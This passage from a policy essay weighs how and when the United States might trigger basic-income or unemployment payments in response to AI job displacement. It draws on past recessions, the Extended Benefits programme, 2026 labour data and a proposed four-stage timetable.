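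The money could also take about nine months to arrive after the index crossed the threshold. If the index first rose above 37 in January, the six months would end in June, and the June figures would come out in July. People would be paid at the end of September if companies handed over their first shares then. Companies could watch the index approach 37 for months before it crossed, which would give them time to move abroad.

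The wage term is also weak because it uses yearly growth, so a fall in pay raises the index for only a year. If wages fell 20 points behind prices in one year and employment stayed the same, the index would rise to 55. If wages then kept pace with prices, the index would return to 23 and the tax would stop, although workers would still be about a fifth poorer. The formula also does not separate the effects of AI from other causes. In June 2022, high inflation would have pushed the index to about 27, even though unemployment was only 3.6%.

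Mills intends to keep existing benefits at first, which suits a payment that can stop again. If a government cancelled the old benefits when the payments began, it would have to restore them when the index fell, and everyone who still needed them would have to reapply. Some people would probably not reapply, as happened when Britain moved to Universal Credit.

### Support that grows in stages

Other proposals would expand support gradually instead of triggering a single tax. In June 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published a framework that uses the unemployment rate as its main trigger (Anthropic, 2026).

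| Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for everyone, insurance against lower wages, tax credits for employers who keep their staff |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, and monthly payments to people who have used it up or cannot find a first job |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, new taxes, possibly a basic income or a wealth fund |

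The top level is the vaguest. Anthropic lists basic income as a candidate but does not yet recommend it, and "historical peaks" could mean either the 14.8% unemployment of April 2020, the highest monthly rate in the official series, or the roughly 25% that historians estimate for 1933.

Anthropic also suggests a way to move from insurance to a flat payment without abruptly ending existing benefits. The longer unemployment benefits lasted, the closer they would move to a common amount. For example, payments of $300 and $700 a week might both become $450. Anthropic reasons that someone's old wages are a poor guide to what they should receive after several years without work. The payment would still go only to people without enough work, so it would not be a basic income.

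Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, takes a similar position in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He would first use wage insurance, training grants and incentives to prevent layoffs. If displacement is large and permanently lowers the demand for labour, he thinks a significant part of the workforce will probably need long-term income support. Taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax could pay for a basic income.

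This condition is hard to apply because nobody can tell in the first year whether job losses are permanent. The newsletter Hyperdimensional points out that the disruption before broad displacement would look much like the job losses of any industrial revolution. If a government waited for proof, the first people to lose their jobs would probably go years without support.

OpenAI proposes "adaptive safety nets", under which cash, training and wage insurance would expand when disruption from AI passes set thresholds. In its summary, OpenAI doesn't specify how disruption would be measured or what the thresholds would be. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* welcomes the general idea but objects to OpenAI's suggestion of temporary help for workers hit by "industry-specific displacement". It compares this suggestion with the narrow eligibility rules of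 Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme for workers displaced by foreign trade.

In *Preparing the Workforce for an Uncertain AI Future*, Korinek (2023) proposed to the US Senate a "seed UBI" that would pay everyone a token amount now and grow automatically if AI took over much of the work. He put the chance of AI matching humans at all cognitive work within five years at 10% or more, but gave at least the same chance to AI developing like earlier technologies. In the second case, he argued, a large basic income would be a mistake because existing benefits target poor people at lower cost. He favored starting small payments now because a payment system takes a long time to build, and the government could also use it in other emergencies.

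How large the payment becomes depends heavily on the formula for increasing it. Korinek has suggested linking the payment to the part of national income that does not go to labour. Suppose the payment starts at $10 a month and labour receives 60% of income. If the economy doubles in size while the labour share halves to 30%, non-labour income rises 3.5-fold and the payment reaches only $35. A token payment would need a much steeper rule, such as an extra $30 a month for each percentage point the labour share falls, which would bring it to $910 in this example. Paying that to 270 million adults would cost about $2.9 trillion a year, so the law would need a tax whose revenue grew just as fast.

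### Insurance against losing a job to AI

Insurance pays people when they lose their own jobs, whether or not national job losses have reached a set level. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (2025) proposes compulsory cover for employees, contractors and gig workers. Benefits would depend on a person's past earnings, their chance of finding new work and how much retraining they need. Companies that use more AI would contribute more.

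The article acknowledges that these contributions could discourage companies, especially small ones, from adopting AI. It also suggests anyone who earned over $400,000 within five years of claiming should repay part of what they received. That would probably raise very little, since few laid-off workers earn that much.

A bigger problem is deciding who qualifies. An accountant might lose a job because the firm bought AI software, a client left, or a client moved to a competitor that uses AI. A graduate who can't find work hasn't lost a job. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* opposes special schemes for that reason. It argues that nobody knows which jobs AI will affect, and proposes repairing ordinary unemployment insurance, which can help people regardless of why they were laid off.

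### Choosing what to measure

A national trigger avoids judging individual cases, but it needs a statistic that is quick, reliable and hard to manipulate.

| Measure | Delay | Revisions | Possible distortion | In an ordinary recession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | About a week after the month ends | Small | Leaves out people who stop looking | Rises |
| Employment rate, ages 25 to 54 | About a week after the month ends | Small | Also falls when people study or care for relatives | Falls |
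| Labour share | One to three months after the quarter ends | Can be large | Business owners can take their pay as profit | Often rises at first, because profits fall |
| People out of work for over six months | At least six months after they lose their jobs | Small | Leaves out people who stop looking | Rises late |
| Layoffs attributed to AI | A few days after the month ends | Few | Employers choose which reason to give | May rise if employers blame AI |

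Layoffs attributed to AI are the easiest measure to distort, though they look like the most direct one. BIEN's *AI Is Speeding Up the Deadline for Basic Income* (2026) cites a count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks job cuts. American employers announced 97,006 cuts in May 2026 and blamed AI for 38,579 of them. US employers normally lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month, so most job losses never enter this count. Companies may credit AI for their cuts to impress investors, but they would soon give other reasons if the figure triggered a tax on them.

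Official statistics are more reliable, but a government can still interfere with them or fail to produce them. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after it published weak job figures. That autumn a government shutdown stopped the bureau from conducting its October survey, so there is no unemployment rate for that month. A law that requires six consecutive months of data should specify what happens if a month is missing. Mills suggests checking the official figures against other public and private data.

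No single measure reliably distinguishes AI displacement from a recession. A law could start payments only when employment falls while output grows, since output normally shrinks in a recession. But American employers were also still cutting jobs in late 2009, after the economy had started to recover. The labour share, which is the portion of national income that goes to workers, may be better for identifying a lasting shift, but it is a poor choice for starting emergency payments because the figures are revised after publication.

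This confusion matters less if the trigger extends unemployment insurance, which is useful in either case. A permanent basic income would be an expensive response to an ordinary recession, when the central bank can also cut interest rates to revive hiring. Korinek argued in slides for the Bank of England that if AI disrupted parts of the labour market, monetary policy would be a blunt tool and taxes and spending would be the right one.

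### When the money would have arrived after 2007

The last long American recession began in December 2007 and ended in June 2009, according to Tax Notes' *CRS Reviews History of Extending Unemployment Compensation Benefits*. The table applies several triggers to that recession, using national unemployment figures as first published. It assumes that payments start two weeks after the release of the last figure needed to meet the trigger, as quickly as the first pandemic payments went out after the law authorizing them passed.

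| Trigger | Month that satisfies it | First payments |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month average rises half a point above its low of the past year | April or May 2008 | By late June 2008 |
| Three-month average reaches 6.5% | December 2008 | Late January 2009 |
| 10% in any month | October 2009 | 20 November 2009 |
| 10% for three months in a row | December 2009 | 22 January 2010 |
| Mills's index above 37 for six months | Never | Never |

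With a 10% threshold, the first payments would have arrived almost two years after the recession began and five months after it officially ended. By then employers had cut about 8 million jobs. Someone laid off in early 2008 would have used up the usual 26 weeks of unemployment insurance more than a year earlier. Mills estimates that his index would have peaked at 35, so his tax would not have started. He intends this, because he does not want ordinary recessions to trigger the tax.

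The half-point rule is much quicker but gives false alarms. In July 2024 unemployment rose enough to satisfy it, and no recession followed. A modest payment that starts by mistake and stops after a few months does limited harm, but a new tax on every large company would be harder to justify if it were triggered by mistake.

Revisions could also have changed the outcome. The first unemployment figures for October to December 2009 were 10.2%, 10.0% and 10.0%. The bureau later revised them to 10.0%, 9.9% and 9.9%, which would not meet the three-month rule. The first figure for January 2010 was 9.7%, so a law that stopped payments below 10% would have ended them within weeks, although unemployment stayed at 9% or more for most of the next two years. Mills's lower threshold for stopping payments would avoid ending them so early.

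### How America's existing trigger has behaved

The United States has had an automatic trigger for extra unemployment benefits since 1970. Its Extended Benefits programme adds 13 or 20 weeks of payments in states with high unemployment. States must pay these benefits when the insured unemployment rate averages at least 5% over 13 weeks and is at least 120% of its average in the same weeks of the previous two years. This rate counts only people on regular unemployment benefits. States can also adopt a trigger based on the total unemployment rate, which must be at least 6.5% and at least 10% higher than in one of the previous two years.

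The comparison with earlier years, called a look-back, switches benefits off when unemployment stays high. In December 2010 Congress let states look back three years instead of two, according to the Congressional Research Service (2011). The Department of Labor's *State Extended Benefit (EB) Indicators Under P.L. 111-312* (2011) shows how much this choice mattered by October 2011.

| | Alabama | Arizona |
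|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 9.9% | 9.3% |
| Compared with one year earlier | 108% | 94% |
| Compared with two years earlier | 98% | 93% |
| Compared with three years earlier | 202% | 155% |
| Look-back used by the state | Three years | Two years |
| Extended benefits | Paid since 29 March 2009 | Ended on 11 June 2011 |

Both states easily qualified when their unemployment was compared with the rate three years earlier, but Arizona did not use that comparison. Its unemployed residents lost their extended benefits because unemployment had been just as high for two years. By August 2012, no state qualified even under the three-year comparison, according to the Congressional Research Service (2012), although national unemployment was still about 8%. If AI raised unemployment to 15% permanently, a rule that compares unemployment with earlier years would stop the payments after a few years.

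The insured unemployment rate has a different fault as a trigger. It stops counting people when their regular benefits run out, so it misses more of them the longer they stay out of work. This is partly why Alabama's rate was only 2.49% when its total unemployment was 9.9%. *Why Extended UI Benefits Turned Off Early in 33 States* explains that extended benefits ended early in many states during the pandemic because of a rule change from the early 1980s.

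State politics added to the problem. States normally pay half the cost, and in 2012 only 11 had permanently adopted the optional trigger. Another 28 had adopted it only for as long as the federal government paid the full cost. *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration* concludes that the system rarely triggers because the thresholds are strict and states can opt out. Errors in early unemployment figures can also change how long benefits last. *The limited macroeconomic effects of unemployment benefit extensions* uses later revisions to identify changes in benefit length that came from these errors rather than from real economic differences.

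Congress has repeatedly had to step in to adjust or supplement automatic unemployment benefits. The Department of Labor's *Extending Unemployment Insurance Benefits in Recessions* (2021) reports that the automatic programme needed ad hoc adjustments to work well after 2008. Congress also created a separate emergency programme with its own triggers. From June 2012, the second stage of the emergency programme was available only in states with unemployment of at least 6%, according to the Department of Labor.

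In *Unemployment Insurance and Macroeconomic Stabilization*, Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese propose abolishing the look-back, having the federal government pay the full cost, and adding more weeks of benefits when unemployment is extremely high. These changes would suit AI displacement because benefits would continue for as long as unemployment stayed high. GAO recommends that automatic support be timely, temporary, targeted and predictable. Temporary support suits a recession, but after a permanent loss of jobs it would end while people still had no work to return to.

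### What a later legislature could undo

Congress cannot bind its successors, so a future majority could repeal the law before the trigger fired or soon afterwards. Repeal is a particular risk for a tax that nobody has paid yet. In 2010 Congress passed a tax on expensive employer health plans that was due to start in 2018. It postponed the tax twice and repealed it in 2019 without collecting it. Companies that faced Mills's equity tax would have a strong reason to lobby for repeal as the index approached 37.

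A trigger law changes what happens if Congress does nothing. Supporters of the 2021 child payments needed votes to continue them. Under a trigger law, opponents would need votes to stop the payments, probably while millions of people were losing their jobs. The president could also veto a repeal. This makes the law harder to undo, but a legislature can underpay without repealing anything. Alaska's has for years paid smaller dividends than its formula requires.

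A weaker kind of trigger would leave the decision to legislators. The legal scholar Hammond (2024) contrasts automatic changes with laws that prompt legislators to act, through expiry dates, forced funding cuts or "soft alarms". An alarm might require Congress to debate a basic income once unemployment passed 10%. Legislators could then consider what had caused the job losses, but people would have to wait for payments until they agreed.

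Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* gives a more fundamental reason to worry about repeal. Today governments depend on workers for taxes and production, and workers can strike. If their labour became nearly worthless, a basic income would depend on the state continuing to support people it no longer needed economically. Citizens could still vote, and a constitutional amendment would be harder to undo than an ordinary law.

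Korinek's seed payment would have a political advantage over a dormant plan because people would already receive it and would notice if Congress tried to abolish it. However, they might not fight very hard for $10 a month.

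## Before job losses or during them: comparing the cases

Korinek's seed payment would start before anyone knew how many jobs AI would remove. Starting that early is more urgent if the rest of the work takes a long time, and past government programmes give some idea of how long it might take.

| Programme | From law to first payment | Until it reached nearly everyone | People | Source of money | Who lost |
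|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Credit | About 14 months | 14 years | 15 million in families that receive it | The old benefits, plus £2.9 billion to introduce it | 241,064 households that lost an old benefit and did not claim the new one |
| Iran's cash payments | Just under a year | 16 months | Over 70 million | Higher energy prices and borrowing from the central bank | Heavy users of energy; later every recipient, through inflation |
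| US one-off payments | 2 weeks | Up to 10 million people possibly still unpaid after 14 months | About 165 million | Government borrowing | Nobody lost a benefit |
| US pandemic unemployment programmes | 25 to 50 days on average | Temporary | 53 million, including ordinary benefits | Government borrowing | Nobody lost a benefit, but many waited months |
| Alaska's dividend | 6 years | The same year | Nearly 600,000 | Oil revenue, through a fund | Nobody at first; poorer residents most when lawmakers cut the dividend |

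The United States could pay people in two weeks because it borrowed the money and already had most people's tax records. Iran first had to register households and make sure they had bank accounts, and still needed less than a year. Alaska waited six years while its fund grew and the courts settled who should get how much.

Closing old benefits is much slower. Some of Britain's fourteen years were avoidable, but even the original plan allowed four and a half years between the first claim and the last transfer.

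Iran could cut its energy subsidies overnight by raising prices, without assessing anyone's circumstances. To remove people from the cash payments later, officials had to decide each household's case, and they got many of them wrong. The slow part of such a reform is working out what each person has under the old rules and how they would manage under the new ones.

This is a problem for a basic income funded partly by cancelled benefits, because the spending starts in the first month while the savings arrive over many years. Suppose the old benefits cost $500 billion a year and the government phases them out at an even pace over ten years. It would still spend $2.5 trillion on them, which a simple costing would wrongly include as savings.

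A basic income may take less time to introduce than Universal Credit, which needed a new system to recalculate each payment from monthly earnings. But none of these programmes replaced contributory pensions, which would take decades to phase out in Germany.

### The American labour market in late 2026

By the usual measures, there is no job crisis yet. American unemployment was 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, after adding an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year.

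The fall in unemployment is weak evidence that the job market improved, because the number of people with jobs also fell slightly over the year and the labour force shrank by about a million. If the same share of the population had stayed in the labour force, with no more people in work, unemployment would be about 5%. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that analysts disagree about what this means. One called the figures "awesomely strong" on the grounds that most people who want a job already have one. But hourly pay rose by 3.0% over the year, less than prices, which is evidence against a severe shortage of workers.

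Layoffs that employers blame on AI are rising from a low level. Employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*) and attributed 20,992 of them to AI (CFi.CN, 2026, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*). The AI figure was more than 16 times October's, so a single month is a poor guide to the trend. From January to November, employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts, up 160% from the same months of 2025, while announced cuts for all reasons fell by 41%.

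That is about 13,000 AI-related cuts a month. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that American employers lay off around 1.6 million people a month in total. AI has also created work. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Goldman Sachs's count of 208,000 layoffs blamed on AI with 319,000 new construction jobs at data centres. But few laid-off office workers are likely to move into those jobs, which usually end when the building is finished.

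The clearest signs of trouble are among young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and find no widespread displacement. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed occupations. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that this gap opened because young workers' employment has fallen by 11% in the more exposed occupations since November 2022 and risen by 10% in the less exposed ones. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them.

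AI may not be the whole cause. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports Iscenko and Millet's finding that job advertisements in exposed occupations began to fall before ChatGPT's release, when American interest rates were rising. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen still find the gap after allowing for interest rates, but it narrows when they allow for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI. They present their results as early indicators, not proof of cause.

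Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate showed no significant rise either. Both studies could be right if young people who cannot get into exposed occupations are finding other work. Those graduates might earn less than they had hoped, but that would not set off an unemployment trigger.

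Older workers who do lose their jobs may have a harder time. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that displaced workers aged 35 and over are affected most, with job searches that last about five weeks longer.

### When AI can do a job and when the job disappears

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, brought its forecasts forward sharply in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Three months earlier, even the author who expected the fastest progress gave a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

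The forecasters' main evidence is an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The forecasters are still working out why their earlier model underestimated the speed of progress, so the exact dates could change again. But several simpler extrapolations also suggest that AI will be able to replace top researchers in 2027 or 2028.

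These are dates for what AI can do. A job disappears only when an employer decides to use the AI, reorganises the work around it and no longer needs the person. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model some of this process up to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from The Anthropic Institute. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, but just under one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, because many displaced workers have found different jobs. In their modest scenario, AI adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the unemployment rate.

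Employers may also wait for a recession before replacing workers with AI. Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, estimates that AI could eventually displace up to 9% of workers. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that Briggs found automation has removed few jobs when the economy was healthy and many more during downturns. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerk or machine operator, fell in steps during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and never recovered. In 25 occupations disrupted by earlier technologies, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage-point rise in national unemployment.

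If AI follows this pattern, the job losses could come some years after the technology. In Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026), macroeconomists most often said the next American recession would start in 2029 or later. They thought its most likely cause would be a collapse in spending on AI. But earlier technologies each replaced a limited set of tasks. A company whose competitor had automated most of its office work with AI might not be able to wait for a recession before cutting jobs.

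Some economists expect much slower change. Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, is reasonably confident that AI will not cause lasting mass unemployment, but expects many unpleasant changes within particular occupations. Some of these changes would happen fast, though together they would be spread over years and probably decades. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also regard AI as a "normal technology". The writer Richard Hanania adds that managers keep staff for reasons unrelated to output, such as having someone to share the blame.

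The strongest evidence for waiting until job losses begin is how little has happened so far. In May 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20% within one to five years, and unemployment is now lower than it was then. But the period he gave runs until 2030, and today's models are far more capable than those of 2025.

If the United States worked as fast as Iran did, a law passed in January 2027 would lead to first payments around the end of that year. Closing the old benefits would take until 2032 on Britain's original schedule, or 2041 on its actual one. A government that expects the decades of gradual change Berger describes has time to set up the payments and close the old benefits, but one that takes the AI Futures Project's forecast seriously has time for only the first.

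### The case for acting early

The best reason to act early is that some of the preparation cannot be rushed. A register of recipients has to include people who file no tax return and have no bank account, and the United States had not found all of them a year after its first pandemic payments. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) argues that neither America's permanent support systems nor its arrangements for sudden need work adequately now. They would presumably work worse with several times as many claimants.

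Mistakes also cost less while payments are small. The United States has 275.8 million people aged 16 or over, not counting those in the armed forces or in institutions. Paying each of them $10 a month would waste about $660 million a year if 2% of the money went to the wrong people, roughly the error rate of the pandemic payments. At $1,000 a month, the same error rate would waste $66 billion a year.

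A tax on wages is easier to introduce while wages are still a large part of the economy. Labour income is about 60% of GDP today, so a payment that costs 5% of GDP would need an 8.3% tax on it. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, where labour's share falls to 45%, the tax would have to be 11.1%.

Public funds need even longer. *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (Cheng and Schaal, 2026) cites the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, who want governments to start experimenting with shared ownership of capital now because it would take decades to spread. In July, hundreds of economists and some executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI said in an open letter that institutions "must act now" on AI's economic effects, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). That urgency applies to several policies, so it does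 not by itself favour a basic income.

A large payment today would go mostly to people who have not lost a job. Paying $1,000 a month to everyone aged 16 or over would cost $3.3 trillion a year before tax. People with jobs would receive 59% of that and unemployed people 2.5%. Counting people who want a job but aren't looking for one as unemployed would raise the second share to only 4.5%. Taxes would take back much of what workers received.

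An early reform might also lock in the wrong design. If AI mainly keeps young people from getting a first job, they need money and a way to gain experience. If it mainly displaces people in their fifties, they need something closer to their old wages. So far there is evidence for both. A government that cancelled unemployment insurance in 2027 to fund a flat payment could find in 2030 that it had abolished the benefit people needed most.

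### The case for acting as jobs disappear

A government that waits until jobs are lost can see who has lost work and pay them more than it could pay everyone on the same budget. If unemployment rose to about 10%, roughly 10 million more Americans would be out of work. Paying each of them the average unemployment benefit of $492 a week for a full year would cost about $256 billion, or about $25,600 per person. Spending the same amount on everyone aged 16 or over would give each person about $930.

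This comparison makes insurance look better than it is, because many unemployed people don't qualify for it and most benefits end after 26 weeks. Congress could change both rules. It could also help people back into work while there are still jobs to find. Cheng and Schaal report that an American wage insurance programme raised displaced workers' chance of employment by 8 to 17% and largely paid for itself. The programme topped up the pay of those who took a lower-paid job.

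Waiting may also leave more to share. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, output grows by 15% a year by 2030. With the labour share down from 60% to 45%, total wages would fall only if the economy had grown by less than a third. If it had grown by more, wage taxes could raise more than they do today even with millions of people out of work, and a tax on capital would raise more still.

That argument fails if the losses come in an ordinary recession, as Goldman expects, because wages and output would then fall together. If a collapse in AI spending had started the recession, share prices and technology profits would probably fall too, reducing revenue from most of the taxes that might replace taxes on wages. The government could borrow for a year or two, but some of the routine jobs would not come back.

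The agencies would also be at their busiest during job losses. American states struggled in 2020 even though they were only adding programmes. If people were also being moved off old benefits, the same staff would have to check who was losing money and who hadn't answered a letter. Britain lost touch with 13% of households even though unemployment was fairly low.

### A timetable in four stages

A government can phase in the reform rather than choose a single date, because its parts take very different amounts of time. Cheng and Schaal would improve benefit systems and labour-market data first, reform taxes as displacement grows, and leave shared ownership of capital until later. The timetable below applies the same idea to a basic income in the United States, with illustrative amounts and conditions. The costs are gross, cover everyone aged 16 or over and assume a GDP of $30 trillion. The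 tax column uses Korinek and Lockwood's estimate that raising each 1% of GDP in revenue requires adding about 1.5 percentage points to a consumption tax.

| Stage | What people receive | Gross cost | Consumption tax needed | What would justify the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Register, from 2027 | One test payment of $50 | $14 billion once, plus administration | None | 98% of people receive the test payment within a month |
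| 2. Small payment, from 2028 | $50 a month, with all benefits unchanged | $165 billion a year | 0.8 points | Employment falls for a year while output holds up |
| 3. Larger payment | $300 a month, with longer unemployment benefits | $993 billion a year, plus the longer benefits | 5 points | Lost jobs have not returned after three years, and a new tax has raised the expected revenue |
| 4. Replacement | $1,000 a month, as means-tested cash benefits close | $3.3 trillion a year, minus savings | 16.5 points, minus savings | |

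The test payment gives people missing from the records a reason to come forward. Reaching 98% would still leave out 5.5 million people, but only about half as many as the Treasury's tax inspector thought might have gone unpaid in 2021. This stage makes sense even for a government that agrees with Berger, because the register would speed up payments in any emergency.

The second stage is harder to justify. Nobody can live on $50 a month, and if AI changes work slowly, the government could spend $165 billion a year for decades preparing for job losses that never happen. In return, it would have a working tax and payment system, and poor households would get a little extra money. A payment of $10 a month would test the same system for $33 billion a year. A cautious government could also stop after the first stage and send a test payment every year to keep the register up to date.

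In the third stage, most of the support for people who lose their jobs comes from unemployment benefits. The average benefit is about $2,130 a month, seven times the basic income. People looking for a first job don't get this benefit, so they would need a separate allowance of the kind Anthropic proposes. The conditions for starting this stage would have the same measurement problems as any other trigger. An ordinary recession should bring only the longer unemployment benefits.

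The government would start closing old benefits only in the last stage. It could first close means-tested cash benefits to new claimants, then move existing claimants automatically instead of asking them to apply. Pensions, unemployment insurance, health care and disability payments would stay. By Hoynes and Rothstein's figures, the savings would cover less than a fifth of the cost and would take years to arrive. If shops passed all 16.5 points of the tax on to customers, $1,000 would buy what $858 buys today.

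The plan could stall partway. Congress let the monthly child payments lapse after six months, and Alaska's lawmakers pay far less than their formula requires, so a $50 payment might stay at $50 while people lost their jobs. A three-year wait before the last stage would also be much too long if AI eliminated a large share of office jobs in one year. In that case, Congress could skip ahead and raise the payment to $1,000 within weeks, because everyone would already be on the register. It would have to borrow much of the money at first and keep paying the old benefits, since no agency could end them safely that quickly.
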